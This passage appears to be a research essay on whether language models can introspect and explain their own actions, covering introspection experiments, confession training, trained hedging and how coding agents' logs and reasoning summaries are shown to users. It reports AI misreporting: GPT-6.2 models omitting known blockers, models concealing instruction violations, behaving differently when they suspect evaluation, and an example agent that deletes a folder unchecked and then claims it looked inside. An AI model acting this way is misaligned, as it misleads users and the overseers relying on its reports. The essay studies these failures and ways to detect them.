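Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a stronger objection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct yes doesn't show which of them the model detected. The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections. Even when given "the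 text was manipulated" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. This suggests that they detect unusual situations in general, although the researchers don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of open models that involved Anthropic researchers, supports a somewhat more favourable reading. It traces detection to a circuit in which some components respond to a disturbance and switch off others that would produce the default answer "no". The circuit responds to disturbances in many directions, so it isn't just a push towards "yes". Naming the concept relies mostly on different components in later layers, which fits the many wrong guesses about apples. The circuit shows that detection has a real internal cause, but a general alarm could have such a circuit too.

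Some reports may also require very little access. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting, but a simple classifier reading the same activations was right 99.1% of the time. A classifier could identify the sentence well above chance even in an untrained network. The answer was therefore easy to find, and succeeding at this task doesn't imply that a model can work out why it chose one action over another.

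A state can also change what a model does without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state representing pain into a model. The state affected the model's behaviour and was still detectable where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name it. Without that training, the model almost never reported pain more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. This matters for self-explanations because users want to know about the states that affected behaviour.

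### Public text and privileged access

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that a model's reports about itself rest on public text, which another system could use just as well. Her main example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Comsa and Shanahan found in 2025 that a model could often tell, after writing something, whether its temperature was low or high, and they counted this as a modest kind of introspection. Zakharova objects that the model could work this out from the style of the text alone. Similarly, if you inferred from your own muddled paragraph about elephants that you had been anxious, a stranger who read it could infer the same.

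Zakharova suggested checking whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song and colleagues made a similar comparison and, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), found that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adds that the models' reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual temperature setting. So the argument about public text holds for temperature.

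This objection works less well against concept injection, because the text is the same whether or not researchers plant a concept. Defenders of introspection can also point to evidence of privileged access, meaning access to information about oneself that outsiders with the same evidence lack. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model did better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this result suggests the first model drew on something the examples didn't contain.

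Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to the reasons behind a choice. They trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights, so that one feature of an option might count heavily and another only a little. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices, which a reader of the conversation couldn't have done.

Both findings have drawn sceptical replies. Song and colleagues argue that models predict similar models well, and that a model is most similar to itself. Singh and colleagues add that Binder's model may just simulate what it would do, and that Plunkett's may have stored facts about its own habits in training, so neither would need to monitor its decisions as they happen. These replies seem to show that privileged access isn't the same as introspection in a demanding sense. But they don't make the reports reconstructions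 from the record, because a model that correctly reports a hidden preference gives the user information the record doesn't contain.

It is unclear how far such abilities extend. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that models learn mostly by predicting text that others wrote, which does little to train them to monitor themselves. Even if training produced a mechanism for noticing one kind of state, it might not work for any other. This seems right, and it is the main reason not to infer that a model that can detect "bread" can also observe why it deleted a folder.

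Zakharova also argues that a language model has no lasting subject, so nobody is there to introspect. A developer can write an accurate source label without settling that question, because whether "I inferred this from the log" is true depends on where the explanation came from, whatever "I" refers to.

### Which label fits which finding

"Partly observed" in this table means that some part of the report depended on an internal state and not only on text. The rest of the explanation may still be false.

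| Finding | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model adds by two parallel routes but describes carrying the 1 | Reconstruction | The account matches textbooks and not the computation |
| A model judges its temperature from its own text | Reconstruction | It judges other models' temperature equally well |
| A model omits Einstein for a planted reason and cites diversity of fields | Reconstruction | Anyone who saw only the list could have invented the reason |
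| A model cites a hint that changed its answer | Probably a reconstruction | An outside reader could also find the hint in the prompt |
| A model reports weights that it learned in training | Partly observed | The conversation doesn't contain them, though the model may be recalling a stored fact |
| A model detects a planted concept | Partly observed | Only the activations differ between trials, though the named concept may be a guess |
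| A model says whether it meant a forced word | Partly observed | The verdict depends on earlier activations, but the model makes up the reason |
| An agent says why it deleted a folder | Probably a reconstruction | Detecting planted states doesn't show that a model can observe its motives |

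## Training models to hedge, to admit faults and to explain themselves accurately

Most of those experiments tested models as their developers had released them, but developers can also train a model to talk differently about its own conduct. They can train it to express doubt, or reward it for admitting that it broke an instruction or cut a corner. The most ambitious option is to train it on explanations that researchers have checked, in the hope that its own explanations will become correct. A model can improve at any one of these without improving at the others, and a user may easily mistake a hedge or an apology for an accurate explanation.

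### A hedge that became a habit

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, hedges heavily when people ask about its experiences. Its system card (a developer's report on how a model did in tests) gives "I genuinely don't know what I am" as a typical reply. The model also hedges without being asked. When Anthropic had pairs of copies talk to each other for 30 turns and told them they could act freely, half of the 200 conversations centred on uncertainty, most commonly about the model's own experience.

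To find out where the habit came from, Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a particular output, such as "I genuinely don't know", would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. Retraining the model once per example would take far too much computation, so the method approximates the answer from gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the network. For these hedges, the method often identified data about Claude's character, particularly data about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic didn't find this surprising, because it uses the constitution, which discusses the same uncertainty, at several stages of training. But it called the model's tendency to turn to the topic excessive and in some cases "overly performative", and said it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such assertions.

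*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, an essay finished just as the system card came out, had already raised a similar suspicion. It compares how several companies' models answer when asked whether they are conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 said it didn't know, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both said they weren't. The models are unlikely to have had such different evidence about themselves, so the difference probably comes from how each company trained them. The essay also quotes an interview in which Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, said the company wanted Claude's answers to reflect its own uncertainty, and that such answers are "overwhelmingly shaped by how we decide to train them".

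The critics' main argument is that two different kinds of training could produce the same hedged sentence. Anthropic might reward expressions of doubt and penalise confident claims, so that Claude would hedge regardless of what it had concluded. Or Anthropic might give Claude the reasons for doubt and let it disagree without penalty, in which case the hedge would be Claude's own conclusion. The essay takes Anthropic's statement that it wants to avoid training such assertions directly as a hint that it had done so. That reading is possible, but the statement doesn't establish it.

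The essay's quotation from the system card omits the passages that support hedging. Anthropic writes that hedging seems appropriate because the model probably lacks reliable introspective access. The wording of the hedges varies, and the influence search also led to other kinds of data, including examples of models explaining their capabilities. Anthropic therefore doubts that the model is only reciting a script.

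In an outside assessment included in the same system card, Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, interviewed two early versions of the model 259 times and ran automated tests. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. For example, its answers tended to favour creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. A model whose reports about itself predict its choices this poorly ought to attach a caveat to them.

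I think the critics are right about where the hedge came from, but that doesn't make it false. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so, and they are still right. The problem is that a trained hedge may appear whether or not there is any special reason for doubt. Eleos found that when Mythos Preview reported introspecting, it reliably added that it couldn't verify its own reports. Anthropic also asked the model 25 times whether it endorsed its constitution. Each time it answered yes and pointed out the circularity of asking a model to judge a document that had shaped it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised this in 13 of 25 answers. The point about circularity is a good one, but a caveat that appears in every answer doesn't help a reader decide which answers to doubt.

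These findings all concern experience and values, so they don't show that Mythos Preview would hedge if a user asked why it had deleted a folder. In some work it seems to hedge too little. According to the system card's account from a reliability engineer's perspective, the model often mistakes correlation for causation, and most of its incident reports focus on a single root cause. A model can evidently be too sure about causes even when it is very tentative about consciousness, but this is only indirect evidence of how it would explain its own conduct, because the reports were about failures in computer systems.

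The system card includes one case of the model explaining its own behaviour. Some Anthropic staff had noticed that Mythos Preview could be curt with its subagents. When someone prompted it to reflect on this, the model quoted phrases from its own messages, such as "researcher-1 died", and identified one prompt as "probably" the trigger. Anthropic presents this as self-awareness. It is also a reconstruction, because anyone with the messages could have picked out the same phrases. But it is useful because readers can look up the lines it cites, and the model hedges only its claim about the cause.

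### Rewarding a confession

A model can express doubt about itself without mentioning that it skipped a step. In December 2025 OpenAI published a method aimed at this problem, called confessions. After a model answers, it is asked for a separate report on whether the answer followed its instructions. The report sets out what the instructions required, how far the answer met those requirements, and where the model was unsure. For the deleted folder, a good confession might read: "The user asked me to tidy up. I permanently deleted a folder without opening it, and my summary didn't mention this."

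The method depends on how OpenAI rewards the two pieces of text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a single score covered the answer and the confession together, admitting to a shortcut could lower it, and the model would learn to keep quiet. OpenAI therefore separates them:

reward for the answer = how good the answer looks to its grader

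reward for the confession = how honest the confession is

Nothing in the confession affects the first reward, so a model that has cheated on a task can keep whatever it gained and earn more by admitting it. Confessions are meant to make misconduct visible, and other parts of training have to reduce it.

OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved, so it doesn't show how much of the misconduct went unconfessed. A rate of 4.4% would mean that one violation in ten went unconfessed if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, but half of them if it misbehaved in only 8.8%.

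Confessions are also better at reporting what a model did than why it did it. A motive such as "I skipped the check to save time" probably can't be checked against the transcript, so a plausible motive could earn as much reward as the real one. Confession training might therefore make a model very reliable about its actions but no better at explaining them. For the user with the missing survey data, that would still be a large improvement on "the project is tidy".

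### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 left out

Nearly a year later, OpenAI's newest models still left things out of their reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". A blocker is something that stops a task from going ahead.

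The system card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles". "Known" means that the models had the information and left it out, so better introspection wouldn't help. Say a user asks an agent to compile an annual sales report from four quarterly files, and the third file is missing. The agent uses the other three and announces that the annual report is ready. It could add a source label, such as "going by the log, I read the sales files and combined the figures". Every word of that label would be true, but the user would still present three quarters of sales as a full year.

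OpenAI found that it could substantially reduce the omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models can report obstacles but often don't unless the context window includes an instruction to do so. Adding instructions is quick and inexpensive, but a business that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 doesn't automatically get the ones in Codex, so its users may get reports with more omissions.

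The test results may also make the models look better than they are. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. According to the system card's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, it leaves out more of them in ordinary work than the tests indicate. It isn't clear whether this happens with missing files, but the possibility is a reason to compare the agent's reports with tool logs from real use.

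### Training on explanations that researchers have checked

A developer needs correct explanations to train a model to explain itself correctly. People can't just write these, because nobody can tell by looking why a model gave a certain answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on the model, turned the results into sentences, and trained models to produce those sentences, using three kinds of question.

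One kind of question was about what sort of text activates a given feature, which is a pattern in a model's activations. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer is something like "city names".

In another task, the researchers ran a model on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model being trained had to predict whether this would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be (Italy instead of France, for instance).

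The remaining task is the closest to what a user would want to know. It used hinted multiple-choice questions like those researchers had used to test reasoning traces. The trained model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

The training itself is ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on a specialised set of examples. For each question q with a correct explanation E, the model's loss is

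loss = − log p(E given q)

averaged over the examples. The loss is small when the model gives the correct explanation a high probability. Tens of thousands of examples were enough.

A model could score highly by learning general rules about how models respond to hints, without drawing on any private information about itself. So Li and colleagues also trained a different model on the same explanations. In two of the tasks, Llama-3.1-8B learned to explain Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each model's explanation exactly matched the experimental result.

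| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had arranged for about half the answers to change. Training raised its score on the hint task from 8.9% to 83.4%, which is probably the best evidence so far that poor self-explanation isn't a fixed limitation of language models.

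On the hint task, Llama got 58.1% of the answers about Qwen right, so another model trained on enough examples can work out more than half of them. Qwen scored about 25 percentage points higher when answering about itself. Some of that gap might disappear with a better outside model, since Llama-3.1-8B is only one model and a fairly small one.

The feature task suggests that a model describes a target's features better when its internals resemble the target's, and that being the same model gives no further advantage. Llama-3.1-8B, the target, scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own features. Two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a mapping between its activations and the target's. These results fit the sceptics'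 argument that a model predicts itself well because it closely resembles itself, though that doesn't make the explanations less accurate. A simple method that copied the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored only 58.5, so the trained models were doing more than retrieving existing descriptions.

Learning to describe features also took little data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. This matters to developers because each correct explanation has to come from an experiment.

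Li and colleagues qualify the term "self-explanation". They trained a copy of Qwen to explain the original, which they kept fixed. Training changed the copy, so strictly speaking it was explaining an earlier version of Qwen.

### Explanations after the model's behaviour has changed

Training a chatbot to explain its behavior can also change that behavior, which could be a serious problem for a chatbot in daily use. Suppose a model answers A when a question includes "Hint: A" and B when it doesn't. The correct training label for what would happen if the hint were removed is "the answer would change to B". But if the model stops following hints during training, it will answer B either way. The label then describes a habit the model no longer has, so a model that learned the label perfectly would give users an out-of-date account of itself.

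Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and never updated the labels. At the same time, they penalised it for drifting away from its original behaviour:

loss = explanation error + λ × drift

The explanation error is the same kind of loss that Li and colleagues used. The drift term measures how far the model's probabilities for its ordinary answers have moved from their original values, and λ sets the term's weight. The penalty reduced the drift but didn't remove it, so the original and trained models behaved differently in some test cases. Those cases matter because the trained model's explanation could match its old behaviour or its new behaviour, but not both.

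The researchers tried three settings. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions with hints. In the second, it judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the cue was whether the instructions presented the story in the first or third person. In the third, it decided whether to refuse a request, and the cue was a description of the user's role, such as fiction writer. Where old and new behaviour disagreed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

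This is surprising because the training had only rewarded descriptions of the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling. It depended on the drift penalty. When they trained a model on the explanations alone, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one. They also ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was simply easier for any model to explain.

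Guo and colleagues then looked for a reason inside the model. They took pairs of hint questions on which it behaved differently and copied activations from one to the other, one position at a time. Copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation across positions of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. So the coupled model seems to explain its answers using much of the same processing that produces them. This is better evidence of a real connection than matching outputs alone, though they don't claim that the model is aware of its processing or has complete access to it.

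The effect didn't require perfect labels. It appeared with λ as low as about 0.005, and with labels that differed from the model's original behaviour by up to half. Labels from a similar model in another family could work too. Guo and colleagues suspect that the labels have to stay reasonably close to the model's current behaviour throughout training, but their own tests with different learning rates gave some evidence against this, so other factors probably matter too. When training the model on other things at the same time changed its behaviour, its explanations changed to match without new labels. If this holds for large commercial models, a developer could reuse the same set of explanations in each round of training instead of repeating all the experiments.

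There are two reasons not to expect this from a chatbot yet. The refusal task was the most like ordinary conversation, because the model wrote a free reply and another model judged whether it was a refusal. It also had the weakest result, with more than a third of the disputed explanations describing how the model used to behave. In both the hint and refusal tasks, the question included the suspected cause and asked only what would happen without it, whereas a user who asks "Why did you do that?" leaves the model to find the cause.

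The user with the missing folder could instead ask the agent a question whose answer can be tested, such as "Would you have deleted it if it had been called survey-data?" A developer could create training examples for such questions by running the agent many times on copies of a project, with the folder's name changed in half of them. This would take far more work than deleting a hint from a multiple-choice question, and an agent can take many different routes through the same task.

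### Would success make the label false?

A source label such as "I'm inferring this from the log" remains true as a model's explanations become more accurate. A model could get every motive right by reading the log well, and it would still be inferring them.

The label "I worked this out from the text" would be false if the explanation drew on something the log doesn't contain. Trained Qwen's explanations seem to do this at least some of the time. It outscores the outside reader by 25 points on the hint task, and in the coupled version the answer and the explanation depend on many of the same activations. The label would misdescribe some of those explanations, just as it would misdescribe a correct report of a concept that researchers had planted in the activations. An accurate label would be more like "this is a prediction about my own behaviour, of a kind I was trained to make".

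But the change would affect only some explanations. A model trained to predict the effect of hints may still have to guess why it deleted a folder, and its explanations in the two cases could sound the same. A label could also become outdated. The caveats in Mythos Preview's answers show how a phrase can become attached to a whole topic. If a developer trained a model to say "I'm inferring this from the transcript" in every self-explanation and later trained it to explain itself better, it might well keep using the phrase where it was no longer true. The finding that explanations change with behaviour doesn't show that statements about their source would change too.

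Li and colleagues warn that better self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model more than they should, and that in high-stakes settings someone must still check the descriptions by more rigorous methods. At an 83.4% success rate, about one explanation in six is wrong, and the wrong ones will probably read just like the others.

### Hedging on the wrong explanations

Users need a way to tell which of a chatbot's explanations of itself are wrong, and a hedge attached to every explanation doesn't provide one. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 explanations of its own conduct, and 70 are right. If it adds "I may be mistaken about my reasons" to all of them, an explanation with the hedge has a 70% chance of being correct, the same as it would have without the hedge.

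Now suppose the chatbot hedges on 25 of the 30 wrong explanations and on only 14 of the 70 right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 14 | 25 | 36% |
| Not hedged | 56 | 5 | 92% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The hedges make the reader much better off, even though the chatbot is no better at explaining itself than before. Someone who acts only on the unhedged explanations will act on 5 wrong ones instead of 30, but will also set aside 14 that were right.

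The general rule is a short piece of probability. Let p be the share of explanations that are right, a the rate at which the chatbot hedges right ones, and b the rate at which it hedges wrong ones. Then

share right among hedged = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In the example p is 0.7, a is 0.2 and b is about 0.83, which gives 0.14 / 0.39, or 36%. If a and b are equal, they cancel, leaving p. So hedging less often doesn't help by itself. If a chatbot hedged on 39 explanations chosen at random, about 70% of both the hedged and the unhedged explanations would be right. Removing Mythos Preview's excessive hedges indiscriminately would make it less tiresome to read, but wouldn't make the remaining hedges more informative. Its reports went wrong particularly on creative and complex tasks, so it would be better to keep the caveat there.

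Training a model to hedge like this requires knowing which of its explanations are wrong. Experiments like those of Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues could identify them, because rerunning a question without the hint shows whether the model's account of the hint was correct. A developer could then reward hedges on wrong explanations and penalise hedges on correct ones. Useful confessions are also selective. They name a particular failure, and people would soon learn to ignore confessions if a model made one after every task.

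A source label is a different kind of statement, but it also can't by itself help a reader tell right explanations from wrong ones if it appears on all of them. If all 100 explanations are reconstructions, "I inferred this from the log" is true of both the 70 that are right and the 30 that are wrong. The label might still persuade a reader to open the log, which in some cases would expose the mistake.

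## Products and prototypes that show logs and reasoning beside the answer

As of late 2026, some coding agents save a detailed log but leave most of it off their default screens. The "thinking" that users of the big commercial models can open is a summary of the reasoning trace. How much these records help users assess a chatbot's explanation of itself depends on whether the surrounding software, the model that acted or a second model produced them.

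### What users can see

Claude Code keeps one of the fuller logs, saving each session to a file on the user's computer while the agent works. According to Anthropic's guide to sessions, the file holds messages, tool calls and results, records of requests to the model, and some metadata. Typing /export converts the conversation to plain text, including tool output. The user with the missing folder would find both the empty search and the delete command there.

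The screen shows much less by default. Claude Code's terminal version starts in a condensed view, and Ctrl+O opens a transcript viewer with more detail. Clicking a collapsed tool result expands both the call and the result. The desktop app's default view shows only the user's messages and Claude's final answers, according to Why Try AI's *11 Underrated Claude Desktop Features*, which recommends the "Verbose" view for troubleshooting. The advice is sensible, but a user who has just read that the project is tidy has no reason to start troubleshooting.

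Claude Code's reasoning summaries are off by default. The unofficial guide *UI & Display* describes a collapsed stub in their place. *Claude Code Configuration* adds that the saved transcript also omits the thinking when summaries are off, so a tool that analyses transcripts can wrongly report that the model has started thinking less. A user who turns summaries on only after Claude Code has deleted a folder probably can't get a summary of the reasoning behind the deletion.

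Some users dislike the condensed view. One wrote on Hacker News that recent updates made it harder to see what was happening. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that verbose mode now restores the full file paths and Ctrl+O shows more, while other users see the short version. Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows detailed tool output by default and remembers the choice if the user switches to the compact view, according to Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*. Claude Code's detailed view lasts only until the program restarts.

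ChatGPT users have more control over how much the model thinks than over what they see of its thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that runs from Instant to Pro, but OpenAI's rules still limit users to a summary of the reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI let GPT-5.4 Thinking present a plan at the start, which the user could correct while the model was working. Such a plan is useful later because any reason in it, such as "delete folders that nothing refers to", was written before the model acted, although something else may still have caused the deletion.

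OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes short updates as it works. A feature request, *Add an accessible “Work Log” for interim assistant updates during long tasks* (May 2026), asks OpenAI to keep these updates easy to find after the task ends, because they explain why the agent changed its approach.

Google's developer interface for Gemini lists the model's thoughts and function calls together in time order, so a developer can see which thought came just before a particular call, such as a deletion. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide, says that each thought has an encrypted signature but may have no readable summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the summaries as condensed versions of the raw thoughts. Developers decide how much of the list their own users see.

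Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it generates, including the raw trace. This access let researchers plant a reason for leaving Einstein off a list. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, its chat app also showed ordinary users the full trace.

| Product | Actions | Reasoning | What appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Some steps, such as web searches | Summary | The answer, with the summary collapsed |
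| Codex | Commands and their output | Summary | Short working updates |
| Claude Code, terminal | All tool calls and results | Summary, if switched on | A condensed log |
| Claude Code, desktop app | More detail in the Verbose view | Summary | Messages and final answers |
| Gemini's developer interface | Function calls | Summary, sometimes missing | Whatever the app's developer chooses |
| Open-weight model on one's own computer | Depends on the software | Raw trace | Depends on the software |

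After compaction, a Claude Code user can have a better record of the conversation than the model has. A resumed session opens at a row marked "Conversation compacted", and Claude continues from the summary and any messages that weren't summarised. Claude Code doesn't reload the messages that the summary replaced, but the saved session file should still contain them until a scheduled clean-up deletes it. Claude Code also re-reads up to five recently modified files at this point, so the model may see a newer version of a file than the one it acted on. With OpenAI's encrypted form of compaction, tool results remain readable only if the application has kept its own copy.

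### Who wrote what the user is reading

The software around the model writes the tool log, so the log reliably records what the agent did, but it doesn't record why. The reasoning trace comes from the model itself. It is good evidence of what the model had put into words before it acted, but it can leave out factors that changed the answer.

When a second model summarises the reasoning, it can change the meaning. For example, the raw trace might read, "old-exports looks like build output. Could open it to check, but the search was empty, so skip that." The second model might shorten this to "Confirmed that old-exports is unused and decided to remove it." This summary is fluent and roughly right about the decision, but it reports a skipped check as a confirmation. Google's documentation for its Firebase tools calls such summaries "synthesized versions" of the raw thoughts, which fairly warns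 readers that the text has been rewritten.

According to Anthropic, the model that did the thinking never receives the summary. So if Claude later uses its preserved reasoning to explain a deletion, and the explanation conflicts with the summary on the user's screen, either could be wrong and the user can't tell which. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude on its cloud service, also warns that the summariser's instructions can change, so the same trace could later produce a different summary.

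Even text that a model writes for the user may reach them only as a summary. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one team of developers found that their agents' replies between tool calls had disappeared. Matrix's *Fable 5 as an agent* reports that Anthropic's servers were summarising this text and returning it as thinking. Anthropic's documentation now calls such notes progress updates, in which the model tells the person watching what it has found and what it will do next. Developers receive a summary of each note, usually a sentence or two, while the model gets its full note back on the next request. In a test version of the interface, developers can display the updates while hiding the reasoning.

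A progress update comes directly before the tool call it introduces, so it is better evidence of intent than an explanation given an hour later. But the model can skip updates, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, when users most need help following the agent.

### Why developers hide raw traces

Developers choose whether to hide a model's reasoning traces. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries.

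Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarising. It probably means other developers copying the traces to train rival models, since OpenAI cites competition as one of its own reasons. Newer Claude models leave out even the summary by default because the answer starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't have to send the thinking first.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it argued against showing users the model's raw trace. It wanted to monitor what the model wrote there, and believed this would work only if the company didn't train the trace to please users or follow content policies. A trace without that training may contain things OpenAI doesn't want to publish. If every user could read the traces, OpenAI would be under pressure to make them presentable, which might make them a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

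This argument justifies leaving the trace alone, but it doesn't make the summary trustworthy. In *Improving Clarity with 'Quote Important Thought'*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Gemini user objects that summarising changes the words and that outsiders can't check whether the summary is right or whether the model skipped an instruction. The user would prefer no summary. The thread's title suggests quoting the important lines as a compromise. The owner of the survey data would have learned a great deal from a direct quotation of "so skip that", though the summariser would still decide which lines were important.

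Customers also pay for all of the model's thinking, including the parts they can't read. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. Asking "why did you do that?" is unlikely to count as a request for that reasoning, but "show me exactly what you were thinking when you deleted it" might.

Developers have the weakest case for keeping a trace secret when it covers a single failed run. If an agent destroyed a customer's data, the developer could give that customer the trace, and a rival would learn very little from it. The trace might embarrass the developer, but that is a poor reason to withhold it.

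### Standing notices and notices about the record

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all used a standing notice. It appeals to developers because it takes almost no effort to add, requires no judgement about any particular answer, and stays true however good the model gets. But it doesn't change when the agent's record does, which is when a user who wants an explanation most needs a warning.

Claude Code displays some notices only after a particular event. If a user leaves a long session idle for about an hour, it can compact the conversation and then display a notice. The notice is a single line in the terminal, but in the desktop app it is inside a row that the user may need the Verbose view to see. Claude Code also displays a notice when it switches to another model because the first is overloaded.

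An interface could go further and repeat that information beside the explanation it affects. The software knows whether it has compacted the part of the session containing the deletion, whether the earlier reasoning is still in the context window, and which model issued the delete command. So it could write a source label itself:

"The model answering has a summary of this part of the session. The original steps are in the saved log."

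This label would be more dependable than one from the model, which can't always detect what is missing. The software can track what text was available to the model but not which parts of it shaped the explanation, so the label should read "the model has a summary" rather than "the model based its answer on the summary", which may be false.

### Linking an explanation to the log

A label above the whole explanation doesn't show which sentences the log supports, but an interface can help users work this out. At its launch in May 2025, OpenAI's Codex agent could cite terminal logs and test results so that users could trace what it had done. The research prototype PaperTrail similarly matches claims with evidence in answers about scholarly papers.

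For self-explanations, the software would split the agent's account into separate claims. It would link each claim about what happened to a log entry with the same action, object and result, or flag the claim if no entry matched. It would label every claim about the agent's reasons "inference", however plausible it sounded.

Suppose the log for the deleted folder has five entries:

1. List the project's files.
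2. Open the first file.
3. Open the second file.
4. Search the code for "old-exports", with no matches.
5. Delete old-exports.

The agent tells the user: "I searched the code for old-exports and got no matches. I looked through the folder to be safe and then deleted it, because it was leftover build output." The interface would break this down as follows.

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| I searched the code and got no matches | Entry 4 |
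| I looked through the folder | No matching entry |
| I deleted the folder after that | Entry 5 confirms the deletion |
| The folder contained build output | No entry shows its contents |
| I deleted it for that reason | Inference |

The flag on the second claim lets the user see the most important fact in seconds. The fourth claim is easy to mishandle because it is about the folder rather than the agent's actions or motives, so the log could support it only if the agent had looked inside.

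An honest agent would have said "I deleted the folder without opening it". That sentence is harder to link to the log, because no single entry proves that something didn't happen. The software has to search the entire log, and the result can be wrong if the log is incomplete. For example, a subagent might have opened the folder in its own context window. Claude Code's desktop app lets users open a subagent's output in a separate pane, so the software would have to search that output too.

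A single log entry can also cover many actions. If the agent runs a clean-up script that deletes 40 folders, the log may show only the command that started it. Claude Code can record which files in a project changed while a command ran, but Anthropic warns that the list may include changes another program made at the same time, so a reader could blame the agent for a deletion it didn't make.

The log a user sees can also differ from what the model received. If a command produces more than 30,000 characters of output, Claude Code by default saves the output to a file and gives Claude a short preview and the file's location. Since November 2026, notifications about background work have given Claude only the start and end of any command over 1,000 characters. If the line "warning: old-exports is the only copy" appears in the middle of a long output, a user who finds it in the saved file might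 conclude that the agent ignored a warning it may never have received. A good interface would mark the text that reached the model.

Keeping everything also creates a security risk. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's transcripts aren't encrypted, so if a command prints a password, the file stores it in plain text.

### Long logs and invented motives

In a long session the software must match many claims against hundreds of log entries, and it will probably need a language model, which can make mistakes. If the model matches each claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten claims in an account right is about 60%. A wrong link may do more harm than no link, because it puts a reference under a false statement. For simple claims, matching on exact file names and commands is safer.

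Checking only what the agent says also misses what it leaves out. Every claim in "I listed the files, opened two of them and searched the code" would get a link, but the account omits the deletion. The obstacles that GPT-6.2 failed to report were omissions of this kind. The interface should also list important log entries that the account doesn't mention, starting with deletions, payments and messages sent to other people. A session with 400 tool calls may have only three or four of these.

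The stated motive is still the least reliable part. "I deleted it because the search found no references" would appear beside working links to the search and the deletion, and all the links could be correct even if the motive were invented. The label "inference" is accurate, but users may still see the motive as the natural conclusion from the confirmed facts around it. One remedy is to show another explanation that fits the same log entries, such as "The agent may delete any folder with 'old' in its name," so that users can see that they can't tell from the log which one is true.

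### Tools for inspecting a whole run

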